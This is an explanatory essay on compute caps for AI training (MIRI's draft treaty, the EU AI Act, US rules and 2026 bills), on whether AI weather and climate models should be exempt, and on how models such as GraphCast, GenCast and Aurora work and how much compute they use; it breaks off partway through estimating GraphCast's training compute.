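# Should AI weather and climate models be exempt from training compute caps?

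## What compute caps are and how a model can be exempted from one

An AI weather model learns to forecast the weather from decades of past records, whereas conventional forecasting solves the physical equations of the atmosphere on a computer. Well-known examples are GraphCast and GenCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, FourCastNet from Nvidia and Aurora from Microsoft. A compute cap is a rule that forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a set number of arithmetic steps. People who propose such caps are concerned about general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and software agents, which they fear could become too capable for humans to control. But a cap applies regardless of a model's purpose, so it would also forbid training a weather model above the limit unless the rule contained an exemption.

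Weather models seem like the easiest case for an exemption, because good forecasts save lives and it is hard to see at first how a forecast could do harm. Whether the case is easy depends partly on meteorology and partly on how caps work.

### Why regulators count operations

Compute caps are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. During training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model, each time slightly adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The number of operations this takes grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data.

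Training compute is a total number of operations (FLOP), while a chip's speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A hundred would need about a year to reach 10^24 FLOP, and longer in practice because training runs do not keep chips fully busy.

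Regulators care about what a model can do, and they use training compute as a stand-in for it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI smarter than humans, would rather limit capabilities directly. But according to its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, people can learn a model's capabilities only after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain the model.

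Compute avoids that problem. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the design of the model and the amount of data, and companies already do this because large runs cost millions of dollars. Outsiders can check the figure too, because a firm that rents out chips knows how many ran and for how long without seeing the customer's data or code. Heim and Koessler add that the measure is hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute and changes nothing else ends up with a weaker model. It also spares small developers, since 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, by Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate.

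The weakness of compute caps is that compute tracks danger only loosely. Heim and Koessler connect the two through a chain of correlations. More compute lowers a model's loss, which is its average error on the task it trains on. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Each link has exceptions, so they call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk". Some models trained with a lot of compute may be of little concern, and others may be dangerous despite using little.

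The relationship between training compute and capability also changes over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen by about a factor of three each year, so after two years of progress a run of 10^24 FLOP could match one that once took about 9 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler report that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the relationship was fairly reliable when the main run took 90 to 99% of the compute, but has become less so as developers rely more on synthetic data and on further training in reasoning. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* considers the possibility that developers will find ways to make a model much more capable with no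 extra training compute, a gain that a cap on training would miss.

For weather models, the link between lower loss and dangerous capabilities seems to fail. More compute may well lower a weather model's loss, but that loss is error in predicted wind, temperature, pressure and so on, so a lower value means a better forecast. It does not obviously mean more skill at writing code, deceiving people or designing a pathogen, which are the capabilities that worry people who propose caps. Heim and Koessler do not discuss weather, so this is an inference from their account, and it could fail if large models of the Earth acquired abilities beyond forecasting. Still, it is the basic reason for thinking that a cap would treat weather models wrongly.

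Heim and Koessler conclude that because compute is a crude measure, it should serve only as a first filter. It should pick out models for closer study, and the results should determine which restrictions apply. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats thresholds as an imperfect tool, but one of the best available for deciding which models need scrutiny. A cap is much blunter because models above it get no closer study. MIRI accepts this bluntness and compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. An exemption can be seen as restoring closer study for one class of models.

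### The thresholds in current rules and proposals

MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes a detailed cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training that developers give a finished model to improve or adapt it. No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

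These numbers are low. The 10^24 limit is below the training compute of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24), language models that were already behind the frontier in 2025, and MIRI estimates that reaching it costs around a million dollars. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would need. Heim and Koessler argue instead that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, so that they catch fewer models by mistake. A ban at 10^24 applies the strictest requirement at a low threshold, so it is more likely to catch harmless models, which makes exemptions more important.

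Under the draft, people could keep using any model that existed before the agreement, whatever its size, and could post-train it up to the 10^23 limit. Forecasting centers would keep their current models, and the cap would affect only successors. The draft would also require any cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, to be in a monitored facility, and inspectors would check that medium-sized runs used only approved training methods. An exemption from the 10^24 limit alone would leave these controls in place. A weather laboratory with such an exemption might still need permission for its training method if it used a new kind of network, although Scher and colleagues want the research restrictions to leave room for safe, narrow models.

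Under the European Union's AI Act, crossing a compute threshold brings duties but not a ban. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This criterion is indicative, so a model above the threshold may not count as general-purpose if it lacks generality, and a model below it may still qualify. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

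The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, roughly the risk that comes with matching the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can contest the presumption by arguing that the model lacks those capabilities or is safe for other reasons.

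In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, now defunct, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genomes, it set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The government therefore varied a compute rule by subject, but it made the rule stricter, whereas a weather exemption would loosen it. Heim and Koessler were unsure that the biological threshold made sense. They argue that a threshold for one field is reasonable only if more compute in that field goes with more risk and the number of developers above the threshold stays manageable. Specialized biological tools need roughly a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters more. It is also fair to ask whether bigger weather models are more dangerous.

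A bill that Anthropic drafted was circulating in the US Congress in October 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), it classes models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, and the investor David Sacks objected that this threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies. What appears to be the same draft is described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* as taking effect only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake, and as making the Commerce Department in effect the only agency able to stop a model. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier models, but according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), these concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

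| Rule | Line in FLOP | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement (2025, proposal) | 10^22 | Declaration, advance approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^23, post-training only | Ban |
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 | Ban |
| EU AI Act (law) | 10^23, for models that generate language, images or video | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
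| EU AI Act | 10^25, for general-purpose models | Presumption of systemic risk; notification, testing, incident reports, security |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, defunct) | 10^23, for mainly biological sequence data | Reports to the government |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the government |
| Anthropic draft bill (2026, proposal) | 10^25 | Classification as a frontier system |

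A cap can also limit how a company divides its compute, rather than the FLOP used in each training run. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of an AI company's compute that goes to research on more capable AI. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. Under this kind of rule, a weather model of any size could be lawful, but it would have to be decided whether its compute counted toward the limit. A company close to its limit would have an incentive to argue that it did not.

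### Rules written by capability

Other proposals specify which AI capabilities to prevent instead of setting a compute threshold. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for tools to "pace the frontier". In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took that phrase to mean controlling when developers may build AI above a specified capability level.

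The most sweeping bill of this type is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their short summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. One is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary contains no compute figure.

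Congress has since published the full text of the bill, S. 5493, which covers more than the headline definition. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, quotes a clause on "precursor" characteristics, which are any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Reason argues that the leading laboratories' current models already meet this description, and points out that the bill's sponsors describe today's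 AI in much the same terms.

A weather model does not seem to fall under the published definition. It works in one domain, predicting the state of the atmosphere, and it neither plans nor does AI research. The weapons trait comes closest, since wind carries chemical and biological agents, but a weather model does not design weapons. It is less clear whether the bill's pause on "advanced AI", which would last until a new federal department has written its rules, would cover weather models, because the sponsors' summary does not define that term. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. This suggests that specialized scientific models are not the target, but his remarks do not legally exempt them.

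Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill was unlikely to pass in the Congress sitting at the time. In November, Casar called a narrower bill, aimed at AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. The narrower bill would be even less relevant to weather models.

So a weather exemption is needed mainly under rules that count compute. A capability rule can leave a huge weather model outside its scope without mentioning it. But regulators then have to judge what a system can do, possibly before it exists, a difficulty that led MIRI to count FLOP instead.

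### Three forms of exemption

A model can be exempt by definition, meaning that it never enters the regulated class. For example, the EU's 10^23 criterion covers models that generate language, images or video, which excludes a program that outputs grids of temperature and wind. The Commission's guidelines use weather modeling to illustrate this exclusion. This form of exemption takes the least administrative work because nobody has to apply for it. The risk is that nobody checks the developer's decision, so the authority may never hear of a model that was wrongly treated as outside the class.

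Under a license, an authority reviews each run and approves or refuses it. The MIRI draft requires this kind of advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and a weather exemption could extend it to forecasting models above 10^24. The authority sees the plan before training starts, but the developer has to wait, and a cautious or understaffed office can block runs the exemption was meant to allow. The EU procedure for contesting systemic risk also leaves the decision to an authority, but a provider carries the duties from the moment its model meets the threshold until the European Commission tells the provider that it accepts the argument.

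The remaining form is presumed approval. The developer files a plan and may begin after a fixed time unless the authority objects. A national weather service, for instance, might declare a run and start it thirty days later if it hears no objection. American drug trials follow this pattern. The authority can still review the plan, but failing to reply counts as approval, so an overworked office lets through runs that it would have stopped under a licensing rule.

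The best form of exemption for weather models depends on whether it is worse to block a real weather model or to let through a run mislabeled as one. Exemption by definition or presumed approval makes sense if blocking a weather model would lead to many deaths and a mislabeled run would do almost no harm. A license is safer, though slower, if a mislabeled run could produce the kind of system the cap is meant to prevent. An exemption can also be partial. It might allow large weather runs but still require developers to declare them and let inspectors in.

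MIRI's proposal already allows for similar exemptions. Scher and colleagues would have the coalition write "explicit carve-outs for safe, application-specific AI activities". They give self-driving cars as their example, and MIRI adds safety evaluations and medical technology. Weather forecasting is not among these examples, but it seems to fit the description at least as well as self-driving cars do.

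### The argument for a weather exemption

Nobody seems to have published the case for a weather exemption as one complete argument. Assembled from the general debate about thresholds, it has six premises:

1. A cap would bind. Some weather or climate models that people have good reason to train would need more compute than the cap allows.
2. The loss would be large. Without those models, forecasts would be worse by enough to cost many lives or a great deal of money.
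3. Misuse adds little. A larger weather model would give a person bent on harm little that existing forecasts and tools do not already provide.
4. The models do not lead to general planners. Training a large model of the atmosphere, or of the whole Earth, neither produces a system that can pursue arbitrary goals nor brings one much closer.
5. The class can be defined. A rule can separate weather and climate models from other models by features that an inspector can check.
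6. The exemption would hold. It would go on covering only what it was meant to cover, despite false declarations, broader models and political pressure.

Therefore a compute cap should exempt AI weather and climate models.

If no weather model comes near the cap, an exemption has no benefit for now and only creates a loophole that others might use. That could change as weather models grow, or if regulators lower the cap to keep up with better algorithms. The claims about misuse and planners concern weather models themselves, while the claims about definition and stability concern everyone else. A person could believe that every weather model ever built is harmless and still oppose the exemption, because a developer might use it to train something quite different.

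The premises don't all have to be strictly true, either. A large enough benefit could justify an exemption that lets a few other models evade the cap. How much evasion is tolerable depends on what the cap is for, and supporters of caps will disagree about that. Someone who wants a cap to slow the industry down can tolerate occasional evasion. MIRI thinks that a single superintelligence, built anywhere, could end humanity, so on that view even one model falsely presented as a weather model might be unacceptable.

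## How AI weather models work and what data they learn from

A weather model's computations and training data determine whether it could reach a compute cap and whether training it could produce dangerous capabilities. AI weather models get most of their training data from the older, physics-based method of forecasting, so this section describes that method first.

### Forecasting with physical equations

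Numerical weather prediction divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how conditions at each point will change. The best-known physical model belongs to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Worrall (2026), in the Google DeepMind talk *Data over Dogma*, describes it as a million lines of code that apply the gas law and the conservation of mass, momentum, energy and water. It has about 200 million grid points, 9 km apart, and advances the forecast seven and a half minutes at a time. Many clouds are smaller than a grid cell, so the model uses approximate formulas to represent them.

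A forecast also needs a starting point, but nobody can measure the atmosphere everywhere at once. ECMWF begins with a short forecast made a few hours earlier, which supplies a value for every grid point, and corrects it with observations from sources such as satellites, weather stations and aircraft. Meteorologists call this step data assimilation. Its result, called an analysis, is a best estimate of the whole atmosphere at one moment.

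A reanalysis repeats the procedure for past decades with a single version of the physical model, which makes the record consistent from year to year. ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, gives the state of the atmosphere for every hour on a grid with points about 30 km apart. Most AI weather models learn from it.

Much of ERA5 is inference, because a physical model fills the gaps between observations. Forecasting systems now take in about 800 million observations a day, by Worrall's figure, while a day of ERA5 contains about 1.8 billion numbers in just 71 of its variables. *Learning from nature* (2025) explains that an AI model trained on such data implicitly learns the physical relationships that the physical model's equations put there. The AI model therefore depends on those equations even though it doesn't contain them.

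### Forecasting with a trained network

An AI weather model represents the atmosphere as a large array of numbers. *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training* (Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical layout of 71 variables, such as temperature and wind at various heights, on a grid of 721 latitudes by 1,440 longitudes. Each moment therefore takes about 74 million numbers to describe. Neighboring grid points are a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator.

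The model is a function F that turns one state, u(n), into a prediction of the state six hours later:

û(n+1) = F(u(n))

At first F is useless, because its parameters are random. In each training step, the computer runs a state from ERA5 through the network, compares the output with the ERA5 state six hours later and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This error is usually the mean squared error, the average of (predicted value − actual value)² over all 74 million numbers. Developers rescale the variables beforehand so that those with large numerical values don't dominate the average.

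ERA5 contains around 350,000 hourly examples from 1979 to 2022. Subramanian and colleagues train their model on the years up to 2016, check its progress on 2017 and run the final test on 2020, so that it cannot score well by memorizing its training data.

To forecast further ahead, the computer feeds each prediction back into the network as the next input. Forty such steps make a ten-day forecast, or rollout. If the network has trained only on real states, errors can accumulate because its inputs are now its own slightly wrong predictions. Developers therefore usually finish training with short rollouts, in which the loss covers several steps in a row.

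### Why single forecasts blur

Squared error has an awkward side effect. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town, with winds of 30 meters per second, or to miss it and leave winds of 10. If the network predicts a wind speed x, its expected squared error is

½(x − 30)² + ½(x − 10)².

If the wind speed is equally likely to be 10 or 30, predicting either value gives an expected squared error of 200. Predicting 20 gives 100, the lowest possible, even though the wind speed will not be 20. The same holds for any uncertain quantity Y, because the expected squared error of a prediction x is Var(Y) + (x − E[Y])². The network cannot reduce the variance, so it minimizes the error by predicting the average. On a map, averaging over all the places where a storm might be produces a wide, weak storm.

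Some models minimize absolute error instead, which favors the median, but this does not solve the problem. If a storm has a 30% chance of hitting each of several towns, the median forecast for every town is calm weather, so the storm does not appear in the forecast.

Forecasts get blurrier further ahead, as the possible outcomes diverge. Training on rollouts adds to the blurring, because the network then minimizes its error at later forecast steps, where the outcome is less certain. Subramanian and colleagues recover some of the lost detail with a modified loss that scores the strength of small-scale patterns separately from their position.

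Weather centers that use physics-based models deal with uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different states. ECMWF runs about 50. If a storm hits a town in 15 of them, the chance of a hit is about 30%. Forecasters can also run a neural network from different starting states, but if the network has learned to average possible outcomes, each forecast will still be blurred. To get sharp forecasts, developers needed networks that produce a different plausible outcome on each run.

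One way is to give the network random numbers as an extra input and change the loss. The usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For two ensemble members x₁ and x₂ and a true value y, a common version is

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

Lower scores are better. The first part penalizes members for being far from the truth, and the second rewards them for differing from each other. In the storm example, two members that both predict 20 always score 10, while two that independently predict 10 or 30 at random score 5 on average. The network therefore scores better by producing real possibilities in the right proportions than by averaging them.

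ECMWF trained an ensemble version of its AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), with a loss of this type. According to *AIFS-CRPS* (2024), the forecasts are not smoothed and keep realistic variability even in long rollouts.

### FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast

The best-known AI weather models share the basic setup of states, steps and rollouts. They differ mainly in how the network passes information between places, which matters because next week's weather in one region depends on today's weather far away. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, compare five designs that produce a single forecast:

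| Model | Type of network | Parameters | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet, spherical version | Fourier operator on a sphere | 433 million | Squared error |
| Pangu-Weather | Swin transformer | 276 million | Absolute error |
| GraphCast | Graph neural network | 36.7 million | Squared error |
| AIFS | Graph transformer | 255 million | Squared error |
| Aurora | Swin transformer | 1.3 billion | Absolute error |

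Nvidia's FourCastNet, released in 2022, uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a map into waves of different lengths. The network adjusts the waves and converts them back into a map. Because each wave spans the whole map, distant places can affect each other in one operation. The ordinary Fourier transform treats the globe as a flat rectangle, which distorts the regions near the poles, so a 2023 version uses spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a globe.

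*FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) changed the design again by combining global filters, which work on waves as the spherical version does, with local filters, which use only data from a point's surroundings. Both kinds of filter have counterparts in physics-based models. The network also takes random noise as an input, so each run gives a different ensemble member.

Training FourCastNet 3 took three stages. The network first learned single six-hour steps from hourly ERA5 data for 1980 to 2016, with 16 ensemble members at a time. It then trained on rollouts of four steps, and finally on the years 2012 to 2016 alone, to fit recent conditions better. The loss applies the CRPS to the waves as well as to individual points. Without the wave term, an ensemble could score well at each point separately while every member showed unrealistic patterns. The model produces a 15-day forecast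 in a minute on one chip. Bonev and colleagues report that its forecasts keep realistic detail for up to 60 days.

Huawei's Pangu-Weather uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer divides its input into patches and calculates how much each should influence the others. Comparing every patch of the globe with every other would take a lot of computation, so the Swin variety compares only patches within the same window, and shifts the windows between layers so that information can spread. Pangu-Weather includes height as a third dimension and learned from ERA5 at quarter-degree resolution. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, credit it with the 2023 breakthrough, when a neural network replaced the numerical solver and beat leading forecasting systems.

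Points on a latitude-longitude grid crowd together near the poles, so GraphCast moves the data from about a million grid points to a mesh of 40,962 nodes spaced almost evenly around the globe. Lines called edges connect the nodes. In each round of processing, the network computes a message for every edge from the nodes at its two ends, then updates each node's numbers using the sum of the messages that reach it. After several rounds, the network transfers the result back to the grid. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model, trained on reanalysis, predicts hundreds of variables over ten days in under a minute, where each quantity at each height counts as a separate variable.

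Yu and colleagues found that every design they tested did better when it was wide and shallow, with more numbers per layer and fewer layers, than when it was narrow and deep with about as many parameters. GraphCast and the spherical FourCastNet worked well even with a depth of one. For language models, shape matters very little at a fixed size. Yu and colleagues take their result to suggest that predicting the weather six hours ahead is close to a linear problem, which needs few successive stages of calculation. This holds only for a single step, since a ten-day forecast applies the network forty times.

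### How GenCast turns noise into a forecast

GenCast gets its ensembles from a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. It predicts the weather twelve hours ahead from the two most recent states. What the network learns in training is how to remove noise:

1. The computer takes three successive states from ERA5. Two serve as context, and the third is the target, y.
2. It adds random noise ε to the target, which gives z = y + σε. The strength of the noise, σ, varies from slight to overwhelming.
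3. The network receives the noisy state z, the noise level and the two context states, and outputs an estimate of the clean target.
4. The computer adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and y.

In a real forecast there is no target, so the process runs the other way:

1. The computer fills the grid with pure noise.
2. The network estimates the clean state behind it.
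3. The computer moves the noisy state part of the way toward the estimate, which leaves less noise.
4. It repeats the estimate and the partial move until no noise is left. The result is one possible state of the atmosphere twelve hours ahead.
5. That state becomes part of the context for the next twelve hours, and the computer starts again from new noise. Thirty rounds make a 15-day forecast.

Different noise gives a different forecast, so an ensemble is just many runs of the same procedure.

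GenCast is trained with squared error, the same loss that blurs GraphCast's forecasts, but its forecasts are sharp because it removes noise gradually. At the start, the noisy state contains almost no information about the future, so the network's best estimate is a blurred average of possible outcomes. The model moves the state only part of the way toward this estimate, which leaves it slightly closer to one outcome, perhaps with the storm a little further north. The next estimate averages only over outcomes that fit this new state. The range of outcomes narrows as the noise shrinks, until one remains.

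*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) reports forecasts of more than 80 variables at quarter-degree resolution. Generating one ensemble member takes eight minutes on a Google AI chip. Worrall calculates that a 50-member forecast contains 130 billion numbers.

The drawback is that every twelve-hour step needs many passes through the network. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) introduces a simpler replacement, which Google runs as WeatherNext 2. It feeds 32 random numbers into the network, needs one pass per step, and trains on the CRPS at each point separately. Worrall calls its success surprising, because nothing in the loss requires neighboring points to fit together. It may work partly because the same 32 numbers shape the forecast everywhere, so the whole map has to change together.

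### Aurora, a foundation model in the strict sense

Strictly, a foundation model is one that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to several tasks. Microsoft's Aurora fits this definition better than FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and GenCast, which each learned one task, forecasting the weather, mostly from one dataset. People often use the term for all of these systems.

Bodnar and colleagues pretrained Aurora on more than a million hours of data, about three times what ERA5 offers for 1979 to 2022. They combined ERA5 with another reanalysis, operational analyses, archived forecasts from European and American centers, and climate simulations. Many of these hours cover the same dates, and some describe weather that never happened, though these failed forecasts and simulated years still follow the equations of the models that produced them. Adding more varied data made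 Aurora more accurate, especially for extreme values.

The datasets differ in their variables, heights and resolution, so Aurora's encoder converts them to a standard form. It cuts each variable's map into patches and turns them into lists of numbers, using a separate small conversion layer for each variable. It then compresses however many heights a dataset has into three internal levels. The main part of the network, a 48-layer Swin transformer, processes this standard form, and a decoder turns the result back into the variables and heights the user wants. To add a new variable, developers need only a new conversion layer at each end, and can keep what the transformer has learned about how air moves.

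In pretraining, Aurora learned to predict the next six hours from the two latest states. Bodnar and colleagues then fine-tuned it for four tasks:

- **Air pollution.** Aurora forecasts five gases and three sizes of airborne particles for five days. High-quality data covered less than five years, and Bodnar and colleagues added older, coarser data. Starting from the pretrained model improved results by 54% on average over training from scratch.
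- **Ocean waves.** Aurora forecasts the height, period and direction of waves for ten days. Waves do not exist on land or under sea ice, so the model received an extra map for each variable that marks where there is anything to predict.
- **Cyclone tracks.** Bodnar and colleagues fine-tuned Aurora on ECMWF's quarter-degree data. The network predicts the weather as usual, and a simple separate program follows the point of lowest pressure.
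- **Fine-grained weather.** For forecasts at a tenth of a degree, or about 11 km, data went back only to 2016. Pretraining improved accuracy by 25% on average.

Each task took a small team four to eight weeks. Bodnar and colleagues suggest the same approach might work for ocean currents, floods, wildfires, crop yields and pollination. Microsoft has since extended the model with *Aurora 1.5*, which adds 22 variables and hourly steps, as well as ensembles obtained through further fine-tuning.

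Aurora is general only within its field. In all four applications, its inputs and outputs are physical quantities on a map. Its training did not include text, computer code or any task that required choosing an action. But the pollution task does involve human activity, because emissions depend on traffic, industry and events such as the COVID-19 lockdowns. To predict pollution well, the model has to learn some patterns in human activity, if only through its effect on the air.

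### Climate models

Climate models simulate the same atmosphere as weather models but for a different purpose. A weather forecast depends mostly on its starting point, the details of which are of little use to forecasters after about two weeks. A climate model simulates years or decades. It needs to produce the right averages and extremes, and these need to respond correctly to slow influences such as rising carbon dioxide, but it isn't expected to get the weather right on a given day.

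Simulating decades of climate is harder for a learned model than forecasting the weather. A ten-day forecast takes 40 six-hour steps, but a fifty-year simulation takes about 73,000, so even a tiny systematic error per step can push it into an impossible state. A model trained on the past few decades also has no examples of a much warmer world. Bonev and colleagues list long-term stability and unfamiliar conditions among the known weaknesses of machine-learned models.

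NeuralGCM, which Google researchers and colleagues published in 2024, avoids part of the problem by combining the two methods. It uses a physical solver for large-scale air movements and a neural network for clouds and other processes too small for the grid. It can simulate several decades when given sea surface temperatures as input. Bonev and colleagues point out that the solver in such hybrids must still take short time steps, so fine-grained simulations require a lot of computation.

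Purely learned forecasting models have also become more stable. Worrall shows that a low-resolution version of GenCast can simulate 100 days while staying realistic and following the seasonal rise and fall of global temperature. That is much longer than a weather forecast, but too short to test how the model would respond to a changing climate.

### Learning from observations

Reanalysis made AI weather models possible, but it also limits them. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) lists several shortcomings of analyses. Analyses contain known errors, particularly in rainfall and surface temperature, which a model trained on them inherits. They use some satellite data only indirectly. They also come out every six hours after a delay, so the latest one is always between 6 and 12 hours old.

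WeatherNext 3, which Google launched in September 2026, uses observations as well as analyses. Its inputs are two analyses six hours apart and the twelve latest hourly images from geostationary satellites, which stay above fixed points on the equator. The images cover 11 bands of visible and infrared light and arrive within about an hour, so the model can issue a new forecast every hour.

Separate encoders map data of different resolutions onto one shared mesh, like GraphCast's, and a 32-layer transformer processes the combined data. The model takes random noise as an input, is trained on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and produces 64 15-day forecasts. It predicts the usual variables as well as future satellite images, satellite-based rainfall estimates, and the position and strength of tropical cyclones.

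Weather stations were harder to include because they are not on a grid. The network interpolates its internal numbers to the exact location, adds the elevation, the time and whether the place is on land or at sea, and predicts temperature and humidity there. Rasp and colleagues trained this part on about 5,000 airport stations, some 15,000 regional ones, and ships and buoys. The model did nearly as well on the 5% of land stations they held back as on the stations it had trained on.

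Coverage is very uneven, however. Most of the regional stations are in Europe and North America, and early versions made large errors in the Andes and the Himalayas. Rasp and colleagues filled the gaps with 2,000 artificial stations per hour, using values from the analysis. They also discarded training observations that differed from ERA5 by more than 5 °C, so even the part of the model that learns from thermometers also depends on reanalysis. The forecasts have other flaws, such as faint hexagonal patterns from the mesh and sudden jumps in station temperature every six hours.

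ECMWF goes further with AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction), which uses no analysis or reanalysis. McNally and colleagues at ECMWF first proposed the approach in 2024. *GraphDOP* (2024) then introduced a model that *Learning from nature* calls the first skillful global model of its kind to learn only from observations. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the current prototype, a version of AIFS that runs daily on live data.

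AI-DOP processes the last 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows, builds an internal representation of the atmosphere, and uses it to forecast future observations, such as what a satellite instrument or a weather balloon will measure. The data include microwave and infrared soundings from satellites, winds over the sea, and reports from aircraft, ships and ground stations. ECMWF runs one version at about 100 km resolution and another at about 30 km. Forecasts can be ready within minutes of the latest observations, but the system must handle gaps, delays and faulty instruments that a historical dataset would have smoothed over.

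A practical reason to try this is the potential gain from better starting conditions. Slides by Boucher, who works on AI-DOP at ECMWF, cite an estimate that better models could extend useful forecasts by one or two days, and better starting conditions by another four or five. A model that starts from an analysis produced by another system can correct only the errors that arise after that point.

The other reason is the amount of data, which bears on compute caps. ERA5 grows by only 8,760 hourly states a year, and developers already pass through it several times in training. When Subramanian and colleagues trained larger models on it, the improvement began to level off earlier than they had projected, and they suggest that the dataset's size and resolution may be the limit. If developers had only ERA5 to train on, extra compute might soon bring little improvement.

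Observations loosen that limit by supplying more data. The satellite images in WeatherNext 3 contain about 70 million numbers per hour, nearly as many as the 71-variable ERA5 state, even after Google reduced them to a common grid. AI-DOP so far uses only a small selection of the observations ECMWF receives. Simulations can supply still more data, as Aurora's pretraining showed, because a physical model can generate new weather as long as there is funding for computer time.

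More data does not necessarily mean more information, though. Google's satellite archive begins in 2016, too late to include many rare events, and consecutive images are much alike. Nobody yet knows how much models can improve by learning from such data, but developers who want to find out will need larger training runs than ERA5 alone would justify.

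## How much compute weather models use and whether a cap would bind

An exemption is useful only if the cap would stop someone from training a weather model worth having. That depends on how many floating-point operations (FLOP) these models take to train, which developers seldom publish. They usually report which chips they used and for how long. Converting those figures to FLOP involves choices that can determine whether a model falls above or below a threshold.

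### Counting GraphCast's operations

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of AI models, describes two main methods for estimating training compute. One of them, the hardware method, multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed of each chip, and utilization, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Utilization in large training runs is typically 30 to 50% because chips often have to wait for memory or for each other.

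The operation-counting method multiplies the number of operations in one prediction by three, to include the work of adjusting the parameters, and then by the number of examples the network processes during training. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the details, because the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilization.

For GraphCast, the two methods can give very different answers. *GraphCast* reports that training took about four weeks on 32 TPU v4 devices, a type of Google AI chip. Each has a peak speed of 275 trillion operations per second, so the most they could have done is

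32 chips × 28 days × 86,400 seconds × 2.75 × 10^14 ≈ 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

Subramanian and colleagues counted operations instead. They used Google's published code to work out that one six-hour prediction takes 2.97 × 10^13 operations, and got the rest from the training schedule:

1. In the main phase, GraphCast's developers made 300,000 updates to the parameters, with 32 examples each. The predictions alone took 2.85 × 10^20 FLOP.
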